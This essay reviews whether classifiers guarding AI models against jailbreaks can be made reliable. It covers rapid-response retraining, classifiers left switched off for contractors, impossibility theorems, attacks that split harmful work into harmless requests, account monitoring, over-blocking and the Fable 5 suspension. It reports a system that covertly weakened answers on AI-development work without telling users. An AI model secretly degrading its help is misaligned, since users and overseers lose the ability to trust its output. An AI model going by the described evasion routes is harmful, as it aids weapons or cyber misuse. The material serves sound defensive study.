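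For each type of attack, the team took one successful example and had a language model write 1,000 imitations covering various harmful requests. They then retrained the classifier on these imitations and on harmless conversations. The success rate fell by 99.6% for further attacks of the same types and by 93.6% for altered versions that the classifier had not seen. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

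When the team retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average across the familiar and altered versions. Adding 1,000 imitations of each type reduced that average to about 1.3%.

If an attack originally worked every time, a 93.6% reduction would mean that an altered version worked about once in 16 tries. That would barely slow down an attacker with automated tools and unlimited attempts. It would be a much bigger obstacle if each failed attempt could get a verified account banned, so retraining and bans work better together than either does alone.

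The attacks in the study dated from 2024 or earlier, and none was designed to defeat this defence. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the retraining works might find ways around it. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which may not hold for a careful attacker. And when one answer is enough to do serious harm, fixing the defence afterwards doesn't prevent that harm.

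For longer projects, it is crucial that developers repair jailbreaks quickly. In a 12-week weapons project, an attacker would need about 12 jailbreaks in a row if each lasted a week before the developer repaired it, but one may be enough if each lasted three months. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case updates its models every 24 hours and buys jailbreaks on the black market when they become cheap enough for a novice.

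Anthropic has some of the same tools. By February 2026 it was paying up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and had averaged more than 100 active bounty hunters a month. It was also paying outside companies to watch forums and black markets. It knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak for its protected models since May 2025, which was better than it had forecast. However, it admitted that fixing the jailbreaks it learned about privately had taken longer than it hoped, but did not say how long.

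Rapid response also depends on who finds the weaknesses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers found universal jailbreaks, which the company used to improve its defences. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) concludes from the company's August 2026 report that UK AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. According to Anthropic, however, many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing a known weakness may also block jailbreaks that nobody has reported.

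### Eleven months without the classifiers

These methods all require the developer to keep its safeguards switched on. Clymer and colleagues make this a separate claim in their safety case. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to keep its safeguards on for a large group of contractors.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic first released models with these biological classifiers in May 2025, but did not run the classifiers on the platforms it used to collect human feedback until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the models on these platforms during that time, and the vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations. Together they generated about 133 million exchanges.

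The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges for review. The p in Greenblatt's formula was zero for these safeguards, so they would not have caught an attacker after any number of queries.

Outside companies vetted the contractors, and many of those companies could not have screened out even the less sophisticated kind of weapon maker Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have been hired by one of them.

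Anthropic could still investigate because it had the raw transcripts. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red teaming, which left 62. That small remainder is reassuring, but the check would have missed anything Sonnet 5 failed to recognise, and it came too late to stop anyone.

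Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report while the classifiers were still off on these platforms. In it, Anthropic described regular tests to confirm that the classifiers blocked the same content on Amazon's and Google's cloud services as on its own systems. Those tests evidently did not reveal the gap. Anthropic also said that if its output classifiers went down and harmful queries got answers, it would consider this worse than a period in which a universal jailbreak was available, but it expected such events to be rare.

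According to thezvi, the August report rates the biological risk as low but not negligible, and Anthropic's main concern about the failure is that it may have made similar mistakes elsewhere. The report also describes a few contractors who obtained a key that gave them unrestricted access to another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low.

If someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, thezvi would consider it quite likely that they had found a route where the classifiers weren't running. Using such a route takes no jailbreaking skill, and making the classifiers harder to break doesn't close it. Developers can fix this with ordinary, known engineering methods, by listing every route to the model and regularly testing that the classifiers work on each one. Even so, Anthropic took 11 months to restore the classifiers on a route used by 50,000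 people.

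## Why do others hold that the problem remains unsolved?

Researchers who call the problem unsolved, including some who work for the companies that build the classifiers, doubt that bans, monitoring and quick repairs can make breakable classifiers good enough against experts. They point out that attackers have broken most of the defences published over the past decade, and that there are proven limits on what a filter can do. They also argue that an attacker can divide harmful work into requests that each look harmless. This last objection is the hardest to answer, because even a classifier that judged every exchange correctly would let those requests through.

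### A decade of broken defences

Safety classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model misclassifies them. Researchers first studied this problem closely in image recognition, where the change can be too small for a person to notice. A safety classifier learns from examples in much the same way as an image classifier, so attackers can search for harmful text that it labels harmless.

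Researchers proposed many defences for image classifiers, and other researchers usually broke them. In December 2023, O'Gara cited an estimate by Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher in the field, that 90% of published defences were roughly useless. Methods for detecting adversarial examples are closely related to safety classifiers, and one study found that new attacks could fool all ten of the methods it examined. Even on CIFAR-10, a simple test in which models sort pictures into ten categories, the most robust models failed on three pictures in ten under a limited attack.

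The image problem was at least well defined. A typical rule let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. An attack succeeded if the model mislabelled the image, and software could search efficiently for the most damaging change. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that language models have none of these advantages. Harmful text has no formal definition, and an attacker can send any text. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so outsiders struggle to tell whether a defence has improved. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, warn that another decade of work may bring little real progress.

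Rando and colleagues also say that people still find stronger attacks than software does, which makes it hard for developers to find the worst weaknesses in their own systems. That gap may be closing, because the UK AI Security Institute has since introduced an automated technique that works against the best-defended systems.

Weak tests made many defences look better than they were. A fixed test replays known attacks, and the defence may have learned from attacks much like them. In an adaptive evaluation, the attackers know how the defence works, change their approach after each failure and have a large budget. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attackers got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original tests had put attackers' success rate near zero. Even an adaptive evaluation can't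 prove that a defence works, because a better attacker might still get past it.

For the classifiers that companies use, the UK institute's tests come closest to this standard. In December 2025, after two years of this work with most of the leading companies, Davies said that "we're a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. In the same talk, he called the rise from minutes to hours of expert effort real progress. But his team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders improved, and he expected this to continue. The universal jailbreaks that the institute found for GPT-5.6 in 2026 are consistent with his judgment, at least for cyberattacks.

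### Why the record may be too pessimistic

Many of the defences that failed were academic prototypes, such as extra instructions in the prompt or a small detector trained on known attacks. They lacked the bans, identity checks and monitoring that the optimists rely on. In much of this research, attackers could also run the model on their own computers, which a company can prevent by keeping the weights private.

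O'Gara accepted that such measures might make models easier to defend. He also saw value in defences that stop only some attackers, since most people can't devise a new attack themselves.

Another reply is that preventing jailbreaks is simpler than recognising images. An image classifier has to label a cat correctly without labelling everything a cat, whereas a language model must never give instructions for building explosives, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues are not persuaded, because people can express the same knowledge in many ways and break a harmful request into innocent questions.

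Those who consider the problem unsolved accept that layered systems like Anthropic's have clear benefits, but they worry that outsiders can't test these systems rigorously because they are complex and partly secret. This is a serious problem for the optimists, whose case depends on bans and silent monitoring that nobody has publicly tested against expert attackers.

Rando and colleagues also say that newer models fail less often on average but have barely improved in the worst case. The UK institute's figures are some evidence against that, because its testers were experts looking for the worst case and still needed far longer than before. Even so, the prototype reply can't explain the universal jailbreaks that experts found for Anthropic's cascade. The record is good evidence that experts will keep breaking new classifiers, but much weaker evidence about how many hours each break will take.

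### A filter weaker than the model it guards

Doubts about classifiers rest on theory as well as past failures. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably detect harmful prompts.

Developers prefer filters that are less capable than the model because they cost less to run. Ball and colleagues add that a developer with a filter as capable as the model could use the filter instead of the model, but would then need a way to make the filter itself safe.

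Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve, even for someone with many computers. In the best-known kind, the creator secretly picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and multiplies them to get n. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time:

answer = r^(2^t) mod n

As far as cryptographers know, a solver who doesn't know p and q must do all t squarings in order. The creator can take a shortcut by first replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

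For example, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so that n = 77. The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The creator calculates that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 6 × 10 = 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With realistic numbers, t can be so large that the solver needs hours while the creator still needs only a moment.

In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request in an ordinary-looking prompt, so that reading the request requires solving such a puzzle. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter doesn't. No filter that fast can distinguish the prompt from a harmless one, so a filter that blocks the harmful prompts must also block harmless ones at almost the same rate.

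The result depends on three assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must be slow to solve, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. Harmless prompts must be varied enough to conceal a message. The filter must have no access to the model's internal workings. Ball and colleagues also have versions that defeat slower and more powerful filters, but these require the model to share a secret key with the attacker or publish a key for attackers to use.

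The theorem establishes that such a model can exist, but not that Claude or GPT is one. For the proof, Ball and colleagues built a model that checks every prompt for a hidden puzzle, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. The headline of Quanta Magazine's popular account of this work, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), therefore goes further than the theorem.

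Ball and colleagues respond that contrived weaknesses tend to become real ones. In 2016, a thief took more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in programs running on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. People had regarded the flaw as a theoretical curiosity. This is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but one example can't show how often theoretical flaws become practical ones.

The prompt theorem also doesn't cover the classifiers Anthropic now uses. An exchange classifier reads the answer, so it could still detect plainly harmful text that came from an innocent-looking prompt. A probe uses the main model's activations, which the filters in the theorem don't have access to. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety. That is a reason to look inside the model, but it doesn't show that a probe would succeed.

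They prove a separate theorem about filters that read both the prompt and the answer. It holds even when the filter has more computing time than the model, but only for harm that nobody can readily recognise from the text. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. They say an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A chemist can recognise working instructions for a nerve agent, so this theorem matters less for chemical weapons than for software with a well-hidden flaw.

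### Judging text by its meaning

An older pair of results concerns filters that judge what a text means. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) start with program code, because a developer might want to block malicious software. They apply Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. No filter can therefore sort all code correctly into malicious and harmless.

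Glukhov and colleagues admit that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they cite virus detection as evidence that the task is still very hard in practice. Virus detection is also evidence that an imperfect detector can be worth having, since antivirus software is useful despite the same theorem.

Their other result covers any kind of text and holds for answers of limited length. Suppose a user asks the model to put its answer into a code that the user can reverse. If the original text is forbidden, the coded version should be too, because the user can recover the original from it. But for any permitted text, some code exists that turns a forbidden text into it. A filter that sees only the answer can't rule out that the user knows this code, so it can't safely permit anything:

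P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ

The set of permitted texts, P, must be either the empty set, ∅, or the set of all texts up to length n, Σⁿ. This means the filter must forbid everything or permit everything.

This proof assumes that the model can apply any encoding the user describes. Language models make mistakes when they do this, though Glukhov and colleagues expected tools for running programs to help. The proof also assumes that the filter can't see the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues say that the strict result would not apply to a method that considers both prompts and answers, and that they did not examine methods that read the model's internal activations. Anthropic later adopted both kinds of method, using exchange classifiers for the first and probes for the second.

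### What the theorems leave open

A theorem of this sort shows that some attack exists or that some mistake is unavoidable, but not how long an attacker would need to find the attack. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) makes this point about its own proof that errors are unavoidable. The proof establishes that there are infinitely many errors, but it doesn't set a minimum average error rate or determine how likely or costly a successful attack would be.

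A filter can make infinitely many errors and still make them rarely. There are infinitely many square numbers, but only 1,000 of the first million whole numbers are squares, and the share keeps falling after that. If prompts were numbered and a filter failed only on the squares, it would have infinitely many failures but an error rate that approached zero. This comparison makes the filter look safer than it would be, however, because attackers look for failures instead of choosing prompts at random.

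The most extreme case in Glukhov and colleagues' paper shows how expensive a theoretically possible attack can be. Even if a model may give only two different answers, a user could in principle extract any text from it at one bit per exchange. At 8 bits per character, a text of 3,000 characters would take 24,000 exchanges. If a monitor independently noticed just one in 10,000 of them, it would still catch the user about 91% of the time:

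1 − 0.9999²⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 91%

Other attacks may take far less effort, and only testing can establish how much less. Under the theorems, no developer can guarantee that a filter reading only the answers will stop every forbidden meaning. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users. Greenblatt proposed a similar approach six months later as grounds for optimism.

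### Harmful work in harmless pieces

A classifier looks for output in a restricted category, but an attacker may not need such output. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) argues that someone can reconstruct a forbidden answer from permitted ones, because pieces of knowledge build on one another and many have both harmless and harmful uses. If so, making a model harder to jailbreak would give developers a false sense of safety.

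In January 2025, a man detonated a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. Beforehand, he had asked ChatGPT questions such as whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but hadn't asked it directly how to build a bomb. The case shows that a real attacker's questions can look ordinary, though not how much the answers helped him.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much an attacker can gain by dividing requests. They began with 4,800 machine-written questions about biology and kept 50. Several capable models had to agree on the answer, models with strong safety training had to refuse the question, and weak models had to get it wrong. The attacker had a small open-weight model without safeguards and could send up to twelve requests to the guarded model for each question. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly:

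| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best other jailbreak | Divided requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |

Dividing the requests made the biggest difference with GPT-5, which resisted the other jailbreaks best. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions anyway, dividing them did slightly worse than the best jailbreak. Making a model harder to jailbreak may therefore lead attackers to divide their requests instead.

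The jump from 1% to 51% exaggerates how much GPT-5 helped, because the questions were multiple choice and refusals counted as wrong answers. Brown and colleagues define uplift as the attacker's score minus the weak model's score alone, which was close to chance. If each question had four options, guessing would score 25%, and GPT-5 would have added about 26 percentage points. That is still a lot of help on questions chosen to be hard and forbidden. But there were only 50 questions, and choosing the right option is much easier than carrying out a weapons project.

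The two Claude models also came out before Anthropic released models with biological classifiers, so their results reflect refusal training. Classifiers would not necessarily have done better. Brown and colleagues tried Llama Guard 3, a small open-weight safety classifier from Meta, on the attackers' prompts. They measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Its AUC was 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks but only 0.60 on divided requests. Retraining it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

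An attacker also has to know how to split up the work and put the answers back together. Glukhov and colleagues regard this as an important practical limit, and it should hold back novices most. In Brown and colleagues' test, however, the small open-weight model could do this for single questions. It is unknown whether it could do so for a project lasting months.

Similar tests now exist for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) introduces a set of harmful tasks, many involving data theft, in which each step is harmless by itself. Its designers built the tasks to be divisible, so the set can measure how agents respond to such tasks but not how much real cybercrime can be divided this way.

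### Monitoring a whole account

Dividing the work into ordinary-looking requests can hide it from a monitor, even though it increases the number of requests. Suppose an attacker splits each of the 100 queries in Greenblatt's example into 12 pieces that look just like everyone else's requests. If people review 0.1% of all traffic, a reviewer will see about one of the 1,200 pieces and find nothing wrong with it. To recognise the project, the reviewer has to see several pieces together.

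Brown and colleagues built a simple monitor that does this. It keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from each user's whole history, and a language model reads them as a group. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger open-weight model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small retrained classifier. A monitor therefore needs a fairly capable model to benefit much from the extra context.

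An AUC of 0.86 is still far too low for automatic bans. If the scores of harmful and harmless users followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless users, or 10,000 in every million, would catch about 21% of harmful users, up from about 6% at an AUC of 0.71. False positives might be rarer in practice, because the harmless users in the test were asking about closely related biology, which most customers never do. But every monitor in the test produced considerably more false positives when harmful requests made up only a small part of a user's history.

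Timing also matters. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) proposes counting a flag as correct only if it falls within a window that closes when the harm is carried out. Flags raised before the window opens earn no credit, because a monitor could otherwise score well by flagging everyone from the start. When an attacker splits a task across several requests, the window may be short, because the purpose can remain unclear until the attacker has most of the pieces.

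Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how often its monitoring catches divided requests. A company can combine only the requests it can trace to one person, so an attacker who uses several accounts, at one company or several, may keep every company from seeing the whole project.

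## Which categories can be blocked without blocking legitimate work?

A developer can block a category strictly with little harm if hardly anyone has a legitimate need for its outputs. Detailed help with making biological or chemical weapons comes close to meeting this condition, but much of the related research does not. Cybersecurity is harder because defenders test systems with the same techniques attackers use. In June 2026, a dispute over one such case led to all users losing access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days.

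### How many queries harm takes

Greenblatt assumed his query counts for the two categories rather than measuring them, and the two counts cover different things. He assumed hundreds of queries for a single biological attack project, but 100,000 for large-scale cybercrime by all criminals combined.

If each missed cyber query causes $1,000 of damage, a developer that misses 300 of them allows about $300,000 of harm. If it misses 300 biological queries from one person, it might supply a whole weapons project. Developers can therefore tolerate far fewer misses from a biology classifier.

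The cyber assumption is outdated, because Greenblatt meant it for models that weren't far better than human hackers. Anthropic claims that Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. An average of $1,000 per query is a poor guide to the risk from such a model, since one query in many thousands could cause nearly all the damage. A classifier that misses some harmful queries may still be good enough against routine cybercrime, but not against those rare, very damaging queries.

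### Legitimate work that looks the same

Few people work with dangerous pathogens, but many ask about biology. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the model's first biology classifier blocked nearly every biology query, including everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. The system passed the blocked queries to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe exempt, harmless uses in much more detail, then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Everyday biology therefore seems fairly easy to separate from dangerous biology. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't say how many more harmful requests get through.

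The remaining overlap is with professional work. Fable 5 still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic concedes that this makes the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

In cybersecurity, the overlap runs through the whole field. Anthropic sorts requests into four classes:

| Class | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
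|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
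| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow |

The high-risk class contains much of security professionals' routine work. Finding vulnerabilities falls into two classes, depending on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. A classifier often can't determine this from the request, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it.

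The boundary between blocked and permitted work has also changed in practice. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) states that the company's generally available models block most cyber work. Anthropic offers vetted professionals fewer blocks on tasks including malware analysis, which its summer list had classed as benign. The classifiers had presumably been blocking some work that Anthropic meant to allow.

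### Whether the text shows intent

Anthropic writes that a legitimate penetration test differs from a crime in who does the work and under what authority. A classifier can't determine either from the text it reads. A user can claim to have the owner's permission, but the classifier can't check this, and an attacker can make the same claim.

Professional biology has the same problem. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research isolating the snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to present dangerous tasks as ordinary research of this kind.

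In biology and chemistry, the developer can refuse a core set of requests without knowing the user's intent. Almost no customer has a good reason to ask a public chatbot how to produce a nerve agent, so the developer can refuse everyone who asks. Some cybersecurity requests, such as those for working ransomware, can be refused in the same way. But much of what an attacker needs is help finding a flaw and showing that it can be exploited, and defenders need the same help every day.

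### What strict blocking costs

The most serious reported case of over-blocking in biology involves the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Digital Trends, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with CDC researchers who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during an outbreak of hantavirus, a dangerous infection that people catch mainly from rodents. The account doesn't specify what the researchers asked, how long the problem lasted or whether another model could help them. It is good evidence that strict blocking can obstruct public health work, but not that the blocking made the outbreak worse.

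OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions for this reason. Answering them also carries risks. The same investigation found that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade the summer before. Experts who later read some of the conversations judged part of the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned accounts involved in such exchanges.

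Strict restrictions do a different kind of damage when users can't see them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model launched with a system that detected work on developing advanced AI and weakened the answers without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours, and the company apologised and made the restriction visible.

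Although only 0.03% of requests would be affected, they would come mostly from one profession, and some of its members could run into the restriction constantly. Hidden blocking also prevents the developer from learning about its mistakes, since users can't report false positives they don't know about.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. Fable 5 had an unusually wide safety margin around cybersecurity. Anthropic had at first considered models of this class too dangerous for public release, as Goldman notes, so the launch depended on the safeguards. The company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before the launch.

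According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company's staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic predicted that someone would eventually find one.

The trouble came from the smaller finding by Amazon's researchers, which consisted of several software vulnerabilities and code to exploit one of them. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter by phone with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Decoder reports that executives from other technology companies also took concerns about Fable 5 to the administration.

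On Friday 12 June, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. The Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline, according to Fortune (2026). A source familiar with Anthropic told the magazine that the government had given no earlier sign of concern. Anthropic reportedly refused to withdraw the model voluntarily, and received an export control directive at 5:21 that afternoon.

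The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Competing accounts of the Amazon finding

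Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that new models would essentially stop coming out if the government applied the same standard to every company. Its main evidence was that other models could do the same work. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

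Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. She has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she calls the government's response "way out of line" with the report. She thinks the researchers got exactly the kind of help that defenders need from AI models. She has relevant expertise, but Anthropic chose to show her the report.

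Neither Amazon nor the government appears to have published a technical account. Anthropic says that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that, when it arrived, officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. We therefore have to infer the government's reasoning mainly from its actions. The Decoder interprets the episode as the US government asserting control over AI technology. If that is right, the suspension is poor evidence of how strong officials think a classifier should be.

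According to Anthropic, government researchers at CAISI tested both the original and the improved versions of the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This account comes from the company CAISI was assessing, but if it is accurate, the classifiers that prompted an emergency order had also impressed the government's own specialists.

Anthropic's account is also weak on the exploit code. On 12 June, the company said the demonstration it had seen found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It mentioned the exploit code only in its fuller account on 30 June. Finding flaws that weaker models can also find fits the low-risk class in Anthropic's table, where blocking is mostly a precaution. Writing exploits belongs to the high-risk class, which the classifiers should stop. Anthropic can fairly reply that this exploit gave attackers nothing new, but the classifiers still let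 through one output of a kind the company says it blocks.

Much of the disagreement is about what a reliable classifier has to do. Anthropic wanted its classifiers to stop the model from giving attackers abilities they can't get elsewhere, and by that standard the classifiers had worked. Under the order, a single known bypass was enough to justify withdrawal. No developer could meet the order's standard with current methods, because experts keep finding narrow jailbreaks for every well-tested system.

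### The patch and its side effects

Anthropic says that its new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that when it fails, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The figure of over 99% applies to one known technique. It doesn't measure how well the classifier would do against someone who changed the technique after each failure, and Anthropic has published no test of that. In Peng and colleagues' study of rapid response, retrained classifiers did worse against altered attacks than against familiar ones.

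The patch also made Fable 5 less useful for routine coding, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more harmless requests the new classifier flags. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained about excessive restrictions at launch.

Better training could reduce these false positives, but probably not eliminate them. Anthropic says the technique only gave access to routine defensive work, and a classifier that reliably blocks such work will refuse people doing it for good reasons. Anthropic had to block this safe help before it could sell its model again, even though it had defined success as stopping dangerous help.

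### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic intends the four-part severity scale it proposed after the suspension both to grade bounty reports and to help developers and governments agree on how serious a jailbreak is. Each level from 0 to 4 is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the result but not lower it.

If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, the scoring ends and it gets level 0, however easy or widely known it is.

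The last column of this table applies the published rules to the Amazon finding. The assessments are not Anthropic's own.

| Criterion | Low score | High score | Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or other tools can do the same | Expert-level help that attackers can't get elsewhere | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack | Above zero, because it worked on several vulnerabilities |
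| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | Probably fairly high, because Anthropic called the technique simple |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or stays secret | Already public | High, because the press described it within days |

The finding would therefore get level 0, even though it might do fairly badly on the other three criteria. The level depends entirely on the comparison with other models, which Anthropic carried out itself.

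The comparison shows that weaker models could produce what Amazon's researchers obtained, but it doesn't show how much more their technique could have obtained. If the technique had worked on much harder targets, Fable 5 might have found flaws that no other public model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models. Testing that properly would require trying the technique on tasks that only the unguarded model can do.

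Companies also have an interest in low severity ratings. Gleave and his co-authors complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. A common scale would help with this only if someone other than the developer could do the scoring.

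By November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, had its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes version 1.0, which closely resembles Anthropic's draft. It scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on two criteria for severity (capability gain and capability scope) and two for likelihood (ease of deployment and ease of discovery). Capability gain limits the final rating, as in Anthropic's draft. Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the framework, although Anthropic had said in June that it was drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

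In the Forum's version, a jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it lets the model carry out cyberattacks about as well as it could without safeguards. This would partly address what Anthropic's comparison leaves out, because the assessor has to consider what the model can do without safeguards. The Amazon technique would still score zero if it gave no more capability than other tools. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero is not necessarily harmless, and that companies should handle it through their ordinary policies.

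The framework was still a draft at the end of 2026. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on it before then. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the framework covers cyber jailbreaks and is meant to help organisations decide which to fix first. It therefore wouldn't settle a dispute over biology, and it doesn't oblige a government to respond in proportion to the score.

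CNAS (2026) proposed a process for that while Fable 5 was still offline. It recommended that the US government collect jailbreak reports in one place, assess their severity and respond accordingly. It also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders were gaining an advantage. If this process had existed in June, officials could have compared Fable 5 with other models before issuing the order.

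### Jailbreaks of Fable 5 since its return

No universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or its successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2, appears to have been publicly reported by early December 2026. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had discovered one, and FAR.AI found none in July with its fixed set of attacks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a jailbreak claim made within days of the launch, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak.

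This record is encouraging, but people who find a universal jailbreak have reasons to keep quiet. Government testers usually report to the developer in private, bounty programmes often require secrecy, and a criminal would want the method to keep working. The UK AI Security Institute also has a long record of success against other systems, so it would be unwise to conclude that no universal jailbreak exists.

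The most recent independent evidence is less favourable. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares leading models, including Fable 5.2, on 17 tests. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. The article doesn't give separate results for Fable 5.2 in this category, and a safeguard can weaken without a universal jailbreak. Still, the finding matters because developers should find this category the easiest to block.

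### Verified access for trusted users

If a developer can't tell from the text of a request who is asking, it can check users' identity and work separately. It can then relax its rules for the people it has checked and keep them strict for everyone else.

Suppose 10,000 requests a day ask for help with writing exploits, and 100 of them come from criminals who word them just as professionals do. The developer would refuse 9,900 legitimate requests if it blocked them all, and help with 100 criminal ones if it allowed them all. If verified accounts sent 80% of the legitimate requests and 2% of the criminal ones, a developer that allowed only those accounts would refuse 1,980 legitimate requests and help with two criminal ones. No classifier could do as well from the text alone, because the criminals' requests read the same as the professionals'.

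Anthropic adopted this approach on a large scale on 6 October 2026, when it merged Project Glasswing with its older programme for vetted security teams. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three levels of access:
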